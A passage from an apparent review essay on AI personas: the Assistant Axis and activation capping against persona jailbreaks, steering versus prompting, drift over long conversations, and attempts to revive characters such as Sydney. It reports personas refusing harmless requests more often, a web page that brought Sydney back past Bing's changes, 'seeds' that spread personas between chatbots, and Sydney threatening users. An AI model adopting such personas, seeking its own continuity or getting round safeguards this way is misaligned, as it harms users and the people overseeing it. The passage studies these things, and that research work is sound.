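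Fifteen turns is also fairly short. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behaviour instead of activations and found that some of the 23 frontier models it tested do drift in long coding sessions.

A model's position on the axis after a prompt moderately predicts how it will behave next. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The nearer the model was to the Assistant after the first turn, the less often it tended to give harmful replies, with a correlation of between −0.39 and −0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies between openings.

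Most of the errors occur far from the Assistant end, where models sometimes gave harmful replies and sometimes didn't. Models near that end very rarely gave harmful replies. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon is much more willing to help with crimes. To predict what a distant character will do, we need to know which character it is, and vectors for particular traits may help with that.

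### Activation capping

Steering towards the Assistant all the time could damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations fall below a chosen point on the axis. With $v$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

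Suppose $\tau$ is 5. If the activations' projection onto $v$ is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. The rule changes nothing else about the activations at that layer.

They set $\tau$ near the average for the default Assistant, which means that the cap probably acts on many tokens in ordinary replies too. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. Some scores even rose slightly. (Anthropic, in its own summary of the work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

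This is a good result for such a simple change, but if the jailbreaks started at the success rates given above, 26% to 35% of them would still work after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests on which they report results, so performance on new ones may be somewhat worse. None of the four tests measured role-play or fiction, the abilities most likely to suffer.

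They did try the settings on separate conversations, by resending the same user messages with the cap on. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user who thought he was discovering a new kind of mind, even after he mentioned that his family was worried. With the cap, it responded cautiously. In another, Llama had encouraged a user who spoke of leaving the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These replays are convincing illustrations, although real users would have reacted to the changed replies.

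### When the directions form

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They repeated their role analysis on the base version of Gemma, and the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding components of the post-trained version. These similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model was reading responses that the post-trained model had written, and two models that read the same text may well represent it similarly.

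In a second, more persuasive test, Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis to base versions of Gemma and Llama as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". This made completions about therapists and consultants more common and those about religious callings less common. The Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model had already learned, as we would expect from Marks and colleagues' account.

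*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines when individual traits appear. The researchers took 17 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B during pretraining and looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what he would do if, for example, he found a neighbour's wallet. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Humour took much longer and had barely emerged by the end.

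The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is still far above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The character behind the same label also changed as training went on. Sadism, for example, became more common in the evil answers.

Post-training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic directions, mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, but the directions still worked afterwards. Results for a second model, Apertus 8B, were mostly similar, except that evil directions taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. So directions from early pretraining often, but not always, still work in the finished assistant.

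### What the Assistant and its roles have in common

An average direction shows how far a role is from the Assistant, but not what the two share. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what they share using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features have a meaning people can recognise, such as dogs or teaching.

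The researchers studied Gemma 3 4B, with about 65,000 features per layer. They sent emotional messages to the default Assistant and to four personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog. They specified each persona with only "You are" and the role. They also had the model write 5,000 stories about characters with strong emotions.

The personas kept much of the Assistant's character. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five personas, including the dog. Another, which makes the speaker describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples across the personas. In the stories, nearly all the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples. So a one-line role seems to add a character to the Assistant instead of replacing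 the Assistant. This agrees with the earlier finding that models often make the same choices with a persona as without one.

The comparison with stories exaggerates the difference, though. The personas and the Assistant were both replying to an upset user, and almost any speaker who was kind would validate the user's feelings. The characters in the stories had no user to comfort. A more informative test would use a long description of a cold person and count how many of the Assistant's features remained.

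Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish speaking as a character from describing one, and called the state behind them Immersive Simulation Mode. One of these features was active at some point in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies, 45% of Jane's, and at least 97.5% of the other personas' replies and the stories. When they subtracted it, the model often stopped speaking as the character and commented on how it would play the part.

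In the default Assistant, this feature was active most often when users expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%), and the replies sometimes became theatrical. Emotional messages had a similar effect in Lu and colleagues' experiments. In longer conversations, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. A developer who relies on gradual movement as a warning would probably miss the change in Gemma.

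### The Assistant in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues found their axis using English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeats the procedure in Qwen 3 32B for 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions.

The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Noise explains only a little of these differences, since the axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Languages with more pages on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.774). Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, even though a Chinese company made the model.

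These differences in direction had a surprisingly small effect on steering. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a well-known jailbreak that makes the model play an amoral character. The model gave clearly harmful help in 51.1% of cases without steering, 22.9% when steered strongly towards the Assistant and 57.7% when steered away from it. When they steered away from the Assistant, using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

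Capping may transfer less well to other languages, because it depends on the default position as well as the direction. Qwen's average default state was above the limit set by Lu and colleagues only in English. It was below the limit in the other 30 languages, and usually lowest in those with the least text on the web. An English cap would therefore change ordinary replies in Swahili much more than in English. Yoo and colleagues didn't test capping in other languages, so nobody knows yet whether this would make the replies worse or just safer. They also relied on machine translation and judge models throughout, and both may be less accurate in the languages where the differences were largest.

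### Steering compared with text

Steering takes up no room in the context, but a steering direction takes more bits to store than a short description. At 16 bits per number, a direction for Llama 3.1 8B takes $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, about 19 times as many as a 200-token description at the full rate. A program could instead store the instructions and questions that produced the direction and recalculate it when needed, but that text is likely to be longer than a simple prompt for the trait.

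A longer list of numbers doesn't guarantee more detail, either. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) converted backstories of about 200 tokens into lists of 384 numbers. These lists were embeddings, which are summaries of the text, not directions found by subtraction. They kept broad features like political orientation but lost subtler ones like particular economic worries. At 16 bits a number, each list takes 6,144 bits, more than the 3,400 bits of the text it replaced.

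How precisely steering sets a character depends a lot on the kind of character. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering against one-line prompts for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
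| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a disposition but can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to portray Marie Curie. This makes sense, since her name draws on everything the model has learned about her, while a steering direction adds the same average change at every token. The results for character types are less certain. In a separate test of different steering strengths, character types had some of the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both tests.

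Steering also had large side effects. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompts, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Poorly chosen steering strengths probably explain some of the gap, and Bas and Novak steered at only one layer.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared steering and prompting more fairly by adjusting the steering strength until steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. The table shows the average scores for evil, sycophancy and making things up.

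| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering with Chen and colleagues' code (first row) scores far below a prompt at equal coherence. Its scores rise to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8 if we accept a coherence of 80 out of 100. So Bas and Novak's finding that steering matches prompts on such traits probably depends on allowing less coherent text.

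Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason by comparing a model's activations with and without a prompt for sycophancy. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They therefore trained steering directions to reproduce the prompt's effect, with a strength that varies by token. Varying the strength helped a great deal when they steered at one layer. When they steered at every layer, a fixed strength did nearly as well, perhaps because later layers can correct steering applied at the wrong tokens.

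The method moves a description out of the context, but it still needs a prompt that works, because it learns by imitating one. For some instructions about the format of a reply, one direction per layer could barely reproduce the prompt's effect. A character with rules such as "generous to friends and mean to strangers" may run into the same problem, although none of these studies tested one.

For a known person or a detailed character, a text prompt is shorter and more precise than steering. Steering makes more sense for adjusting the strength of a single trait, which is hard to do with adjectives, or for keeping a model near a character it already has. The two can also be combined. In most of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests on format instructions, adding steering to the prompt improved compliance, though it often reduced coherence somewhat.

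### Signs of oversteering

Bas and Novak found that, for most of their behaviours, the trait score rises at first as the strength increases, peaks at a low or moderate strength and then falls. Coherence and relevance fell from the start, so the trait score can rise while replies are already getting worse.

The first sign is usually that the model stops answering the question. A model made humorous, for example, responds to a request for a recipe with jokes about cooking and never gives the quantities. Later it repeats itself or writes sentences that don't follow from one another. Another sign is that different roles begin to sound alike, as when the economist and engineer roles in Lu and colleagues' work all took on a mystical style.

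A judge that scores only the trait can miss all of this, and may even give a caricature a higher score. It is safer to score relevance and coherence separately, start with a low strength, and stop raising it when either score falls below a limit chosen in advance.

The right steering strength is hard to predict. Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how well the direction worked (correlation −0.045). In the case they report, a vegan persona, directions computed from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Strengths also don't carry over between models, because some models have much larger activations than others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the typical activation size at the steered layer. This makes strengths comparable across models, but each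 new direction still has to be tested separately.

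## Checking whether the character lasts through a long conversation

Most of the scores so far come from a single reply or a short exchange. Over a longer conversation, a model can gradually move away from the intended character, which is called persona drift. A specification can therefore pass every test on the first reply but lose much of its effect by the fiftieth.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA-2-chat 70B, now a very old model, talk to each other for eight rounds, where a round is one message from each side. Each copy had its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to reply only in French and the other to be joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a fixed question and had the model answer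 again. A short program scored each answer. For the French prompt, it estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

Over 200 conversations, the models gradually stopped following their own prompts within eight rounds. They also began to follow their partner's prompt, which they had never seen, apparently picking it up from the partner's replies.

### How to test for drift

The same design works for a character in a current model:

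1. Write probe questions on which the target character and the default Assistant should differ, and a few on which they should agree. Include choices and tasks as well as questions about the character.
2. Run a long conversation and save it.
3. Copy the conversation at fixed points, such as after 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 rounds. Ask each probe in a fresh copy and then delete the copy.
4. Score the answers for fidelity to the character.
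5. Run the same user messages without the specification and score those answers in the same way.
6. Repeat with other topics and other conversation partners, and with the messages in a different order.

Deleting the copies matters because a probe that stays in the conversation reminds the model of its character, just as a questionnaire does. The run without a specification matters because the default Assistant also changes as a conversation gets longer. If $s(t)$ is the character's score after $t$ rounds and $s_{\text{none}}(t)$ is the default's, the share of the specification's effect that remains is

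$$R(t) = \frac{s(t) - s_{\text{none}}(t)}{s(0) - s_{\text{none}}(0)}$$

Suppose the character scores 4.5 out of 5 at the start and the default scores 1.5, and after 50 rounds they score 3.5 and 2. The character's score has fallen by less than a quarter, but the gap between them has halved from 3 points to 1.5, so $R$ is 0.5.

*SPASM* (2026) measures change without a judge. It embeds each probe answer and computes the cosine distance from the answer the model gave before the conversation started. This detects change but not its direction, and a character that was wrong from the start gets a perfect score if its answers stay the same.

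### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of this kind. They had seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott. Each system prompt contained the character's name, a description and an instruction to stay in character.

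The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds and were of two types. In persona-directed conversations, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, work and values. In goal-oriented conversations, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or help with a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the test questions at each point. They also ran every conversation without a persona.

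| Measure | Persona-directed | Goal-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Fell | Fell further |
| Answers to questions about the character | Fell | Fell about as much |
| Quality on general instructions | Rose towards the default | Rose, then fell |
| Following precise constraints | No clear trend | Fell |
| Refusing harmful requests | Rose towards the default | Rose towards the default |
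| Refusing harmless requests | Rose | Did not rise |

The characters' Big Five traits also moved away from their correct values and towards those of the default model, which had no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues looked for this shift in the wording using a tool that finds patterns (sets of words) that distinguish two groups of texts. Gaston's replies contained "Magnificent", for example, while the default model's contained "As an AI". As conversations got longer, the persona's patterns became rarer and the default's more common. After the full conversation, the tool found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the two, so the characters had faded considerably but not disappeared.

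The longest conversation took up 110,000 tokens in a model that can hold 262,000, so the models had not run out of room for the description.

At the start of a conversation, the personas were more willing than the default to help with harmful requests, and they became safer as they faded. When a user asked Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, how to kill someone as painfully as possible, it began to answer if asked at the start but refused after 102 rounds. Fading improves safety only if the default is safer than the persona. Safety rules that a developer puts in the system prompt can fade too, which could make the model less safe.

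The personas already refused more harmless requests than the default did, and they came to refuse even more during the interviews, so this rise doesn't look like a return to the default. At the start, Gemma's Mary Sibley, a witch, would explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds she refused.

Characters faded less in larger models, but still faded by a significant amount in the largest. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they didn't respond to a character's slips, whereas a real user might have complained or played along. All eight characters have names that probably appear in the models' training data. A private person defined only by the description might fade faster, but the experiment didn't include one.

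### Tests on newer models

Newer models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 14 replies.

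An earlier experiment by much of the same group suggests a milder explanation for this apparent collapse. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, ratings of the students with the strongest symptoms fell by 4.0 points out of 36 over nine exchanges when a friend asked open-ended questions, but by only 0.1 points when fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. The students' answers to a questionnaire about themselves barely changed in the open-ended conversations. A student who has moved on to weekend plans has few chances to show trouble with homework, so a falling score may reflect a change of topic rather than a change of character. A drift test therefore has to use the same probes at every point.

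Models also differ in how well they maintain a character. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that observer ratings of personas with strong ADHD symptoms fell by 5.5 points out of 36 between turns 6 and 18 for GPT 5.1, but by only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Explicit rules seem easier to keep than tendencies. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how well seven models kept to various constraints in long dialogues. Six scored between 90% and 100%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62%. A character could break all at once. For eight turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a formal Victorian correspondent who never used contractions. Then the user sent an emotional message, and the model replied "That's a great point!" and dropped the formal style altogether. Emotional messages came before 71% of the sampled persona failures.

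The default Assistant can drift too, and *ContextEcho* tested this with real coding sessions. At several points in a session, the researchers copied the context and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, a model typically said it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the answers sounded like the usual Assistant, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session. In a later extension, the drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

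Across 57 sessions, this drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift seems to depend more on the kind of text in the context than on the length of the session. Lu and colleagues likewise found that movement along the Assistant Axis depended on the type of conversation. However, the size of the effect in *ContextEcho* is uncertain, because scores from judges in five model families differed even in its average direction.

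### When models talk to each other

If a conversation pulls a model towards its default behaviour, two copies of the same model talking to each other should end up behaving in a way typical of that model. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They use "attractor state" to mean a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever the topic.

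They turned each final reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic. A model's final replies then form a cloud of points around a centre $\mu$. Let $W_A$ be the average squared distance of model A's points from their centre, and $d^2_{AB}$ the average squared distance between a point of A's and a point of B's. The separation score compares A with its nearest neighbour:

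$$S_A = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2_{AB}}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. All eight models they list pass, from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But this test is impossible to fail. Expanding the squared distances gives

$$d^2_{AB} = W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

which is never smaller than $W_A$. Two models with identical clouds would score 2. Four of the eight score below that and three score between 2.05 and 2.39, so only Gemini Flash clearly stands apart on this measure.

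Other evidence for the regions is stronger. The conversations started close together and separated by model as they went on. When Ko and Geiping reran some of them with different random seeds, they ended in similar places, and the pattern remained when the models had no side to argue for.

The regions also correspond to recognisable habits. Claude 4.5 Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 disagreed the most, and Nemotron was forceful but agreeable. A model's region is wherever its conversations ended, so there is no rate for reaching it. Ko and Geiping do cite a rate for a state that Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Anthropic found that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

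When different models debated, they usually moved towards each other. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from where it ends up when debating a copy of itself to where its partner ends up when debating its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way on average and Claude 4.5 Haiku 27%. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. Random variation between runs produces some apparent movement even if neither model influences the other, so the percentages are probably too high and the difference between the models is more informative.

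A drift test with a simulated user measures how the two models behave together. If both sides run on the same model, they share a default character, which could make the specified character fade faster than it would with a person.

### Why characters fade

One explanation is dilution. A 200-token description makes up 10% of a 2,000-token context but only 0.2% of a 100,000-token one. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, so the description may have less influence as the context grows. If this were the whole explanation, the character would fade by the same amount after any text of the same length.

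What the other speaker adds to a conversation appears to weaken a character more than length alone does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that goal-oriented conversations weakened characters more than interviews did, even after controlling for the number of tokens. Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that the system prompt received in a smaller LLaMA-2 model. This share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas an even spread of attention would have made it shrink with every token.

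Another explanation is that the character drifts back toward the model's trained default. If so, a fading character should become more like the model without a persona, and the growing similarity between the two supports this. Characters close to the default should also hardly fade. Students with few ADHD symptoms did stay stable, but their scores were already near zero and had almost no room to fall. The default alone can't explain why characters fade over time, because the weights are the same at the first reply as at the fiftieth, so something else must change during the conversation.

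The model's own replies could cause that change. In the Bayesian account, each reply becomes evidence about who is speaking, so a reply that sounds like the Assistant makes the next one more likely to sound like the Assistant. This predicts that interviews preserve a character better than recipes do, which matches the results.

But replies alone should not cause a steady decline. Suppose a model gives Lestat a probability of 80% and the Assistant 20%. Lestat's replies are theatrical 90% of the time and the Assistant's 10% of the time. The next reply will be theatrical with a probability of 74%, which raises Lestat to 97%. Otherwise it will be plain, which lowers him to 31%. The average is still exactly 80%:

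$$0.74 \times 0.973 + 0.26 \times 0.308 \approx 0.80$$

If a model updated perfectly on its own replies, some conversations would settle on Lestat and others would lose him, so we would expect the results to spread out over time without declining on average. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did find that the standard deviation of ratings for strong personas rose from 2.5 to 3.9, although some of that increase came from personas fading at different rates in different models.

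A character would decline steadily if the evidence in the conversation consistently favoured the Assistant, and the user's messages may provide that evidence. A request for a shortbread recipe is much more typical of a conversation with a chatbot than of one with a vampire, and a useful recipe reads much the same whichever of them writes it. The most likely explanation therefore combines all three: the description loses influence, ordinary requests and the replies to them count as evidence that the speaker is the Assistant, and the trained default determines where the character ends up.

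A researcher could separate these causes by keeping the persona prompt and the user's messages but replacing the saved replies with ones from the default model, cut to the same length. The character should fade as before if dilution is the main cause, and much faster if the model's own replies are.

### Whether restating the description helps

Restating the description helps, but not enough to stop the drift. Leins and colleagues compared several interventions in their 1,200 conversations. They inserted either the complete description or a two-sentence reminder three times on a fixed schedule. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction whenever the two differed too much.

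| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The figure for specific corrections is impressive, but the model that wrote them could see the student's score on every item the judges rated. The corrections may therefore have improved the score more than the character. A test with different questions would show whether this happened. Restating the description only after signs of drift worked no better overall than restating it on a fixed schedule.

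The full description had a strong but brief effect. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when the researchers had just inserted it, and fell by 5.2 when they hadn't. The steep early decline, before any intervention, makes this difference look larger. The researchers removed the text after one reply, while each score covered two, so leaving it in the context might work better.

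Restating would be less of a burden if drift eventually stopped by itself. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does. They measured how far the predictions of three older models were from GPT-4.1's as the models pursued a user's goal, and fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

If $b$ is negative, large divergences tend to shrink and the process settles at $D^* = -a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $D^*$ was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. However, noise alone makes $b$ negative, because an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. The raw divergences stayed within a narrow range, which is better evidence of settling, but the conversations were short and tested goals instead of characters. In the ADHD conversations, the scores were still falling at the end.

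In *ContextEcho*, inserting a single 78-token exchange returned nearly all the models to the usual Assistant style. The exchange stated outright that they had no aesthetic preferences, which largely supplied the answers. On separate tests of output format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of identity worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from interrupting the conversation.

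Repeating a specification also uses more context. If a developer inserts a 200-token description before each of 100 replies and leaves every copy in place, the copies take up 20,000 tokens. A program that inserts them is hardly longer than the description itself, because a loop can reuse the same text. For long conversations, it therefore makes sense to report both the description's length and how often the developer needs to repeat it.

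## Bringing a character back in a new session or another model

When a conversation ends, its context is lost. A new session with the same model starts from the same weights, so the same specification should bring the character back about as well as it did the first time. Bringing the character back is harder when the developer has changed or withdrawn the model, because part of the character was in the old weights.

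In the complexity measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the character has complexity $C(T_d \mid \theta_{\text{old}})$ on the old model and $C(T_d \mid \theta_{\text{new}})$ on the new one. Suppose 600 bits were enough on the old model and the new one needs 2,000. The extra 1,400 bits cover things the old model did without being told, so they probably aren't in anyone's saved prompt. The new model can also need fewer bits than the old one, if its training data included text about the character.

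People have tried to recover characters with text in at least three well-known cases. None was a controlled experiment, and most of the evidence comes from people who badly wanted the character back.

### Sydney

Sydney was the code name of the Bing chatbot that threatened some users and declared its love for others in early 2023. Its system prompt soon leaked. The lines Willison (2023) reproduced are mostly rules for Sydney, such as to introduce itself with "This is Bing" and not to reveal its code name. None specifies an emotional character. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, think the persona arose by accident from a long and strange prompt, probably imperfect training in following instructions, and a badly chosen token-sampling method.

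Microsoft first capped conversations with Sydney, the persona of its Bing chatbot, at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, saying that very long chats could confuse the model (*The new Bing & Edge*). Within a few weeks of Sydney's appearance, further changes had made it impossible to bring out the persona in the usual way.

In late April, the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina put up a web page with 160 words of instructions, and a version of Sydney reappeared in Bing. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, it asked Giardina to marry it and told him "I would like to be me, but more". The page had over 1,000 visitors in its first 24 hours and stopped working in mid-May.

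The 160 words are roughly 210 tokens, or about 3,600 bits at 17 bits a token. That is enough for a decent sketch of a character, so we can't tell from the length alone where this Sydney came from. Bing's model may still have had the old tendencies, in which case the page only had to get past whatever suppressed them. Or the model may have been playing a well-known character, as it would play a pirate. Newspapers had described Sydney at length by April, and Bing, as a search engine, could look those descriptions up. The marriage proposal fits both explanations, because people remembered Sydney for declaring love and any imitation would include that.

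Later models need even less text. Sydney's conversations and the articles about them spread across the web and into training data, so newer models can imitate the persona from its name. Milička and Bednářová collected examples by having twelve models (their paper lists eleven) write children's fables on topics such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote 126 fables with no system prompt, 126 with the original Bing prompt, and 126 with just the words "You are Sydney", for a total of 4,536 across all models.

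The original prompt often worked badly. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of its 126 requests, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet said it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable. The rules about secrecy may have caused the refusals. Whatever the cause, the text that accompanied the original character is not necessarily the best for recovering it.

The three-word prompt seems to have brought back some of Sydney's style. The original often wrote strings of nearly identical phrases, probably because of its sampling method. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as Sydney, wrote a fable that used a row of very short sentences to say that one animal could admit to another that she was confused, afraid and in need of help. If this is a real imitation, the model has copied a technical fault as part of Sydney's personality. But Milička and Bednářová give examples without counts, and language models often use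 parallel phrases even when nobody has mentioned Sydney.

They leave open whether the two Sydneys resemble each other more than either resembles the default, and whether the persona matters more than the model. A test would need a control such as "You are Melbourne", since a new name alone might change the fables.

The usual way of measuring faithfulness doesn't work for any of these versions, because the original model is no longer available and we therefore have no score for the full character, $s_{\text{full}}$. We can only compare them with surviving transcripts, which people tended to save because something strange had happened in them.

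### Seeds

In 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with a name and a strong interest in spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described the pattern after searching through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users shared short prompts called "seeds", meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also made "spores", collections of information about one particular persona, meant to let it continue somewhere else.

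Lopez tried "a few" seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them brought out a persona of the right general kind. This is interesting because users complained that ChatGPT 5 was less inclined to such personas than GPT-4o, where most of them had started, but it is very little evidence. If "a few" means six and three of them worked, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 12% to 88%. Lopez also judged the replies knowing what each seed was supposed to do, and reports no comparison with other text. That comparison matters because a model will often answer a page of mystical prose in the same style, whether or not the page is a seed.

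A more basic objection is that a seed may carry almost no information about the persona. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay responding to Lopez, suggests an analogy with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion doesn't need to carry instructions for the new shape, because the other protein can already fold that way. Likewise, a seed might only tip a model into a state it already favours, like the attractor states that Ko and Geiping looked for in debates.

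Several of Lopez's own observations support this:

- GPT-4o was nearly the only model that fell into such a persona when nobody was trying to produce one.
- Almost no cases date from before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been out since May 2024. The number rose sharply soon after an update to the model on 27 March.
- Many users seem to have arrived at the same themes separately. Some were upset to find their insights in other people's posts and concluded that somebody had stolen them.

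The timing suggests that a change in the model mattered more than someone finding a good prompt, although ChatGPT also gained a memory of past chats around then. There is also some evidence from other models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved texts to spread quite different ideas between AI agents, and found that the texts tended to converge on one "viral persona", largely regardless of the idea. However, a language model wrote the variations, so its biases may have contributed to the convergence.

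However, Lopez found that most seeds also describe or evoke the persona they are meant to produce, so they aren't arbitrary triggers. About half of the seeds failed on ChatGPT 5, which suggests that the wording matters, unless those failures were due to chance. Users also moved individual personas to other models, with names and histories that a general tendency towards mysticism could not supply.

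Both accounts could be partly right. A seed's vocabulary might be enough to put a model into the mystical state, while a name and a few details determine which persona appears. Seeds would then be good at producing a mystical companion but poor at recovering a particular one, so they would not satisfy a user who wants last month's companion back.

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that seeds will split into distinct strains, and suggests checking in late 2026. It also predicts that behaviours such as seeking continuity will survive a move between models better than decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If different strains reliably produce different personas, the seeds must carry some information about those personas. If the personas all still look the same, the models are probably supplying most of that information.

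How easily a persona can be brought back may change over time, as it did for Sydney, because some users posted their personas' manifestos to get them into later models' training data.

### Companions on GPT-4o

Most AI companions, unlike Sydney and the mystical personas, have not left much text on the web. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users, including people who had spent months talking to a companion on it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes the protest that followed. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. In January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each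 day (OpenAI, 2026).

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 17% of the discussion concerned model updates and loss. Users shared several ways of preserving a companion:

- They saved important conversations as logs, PDFs or diaries.
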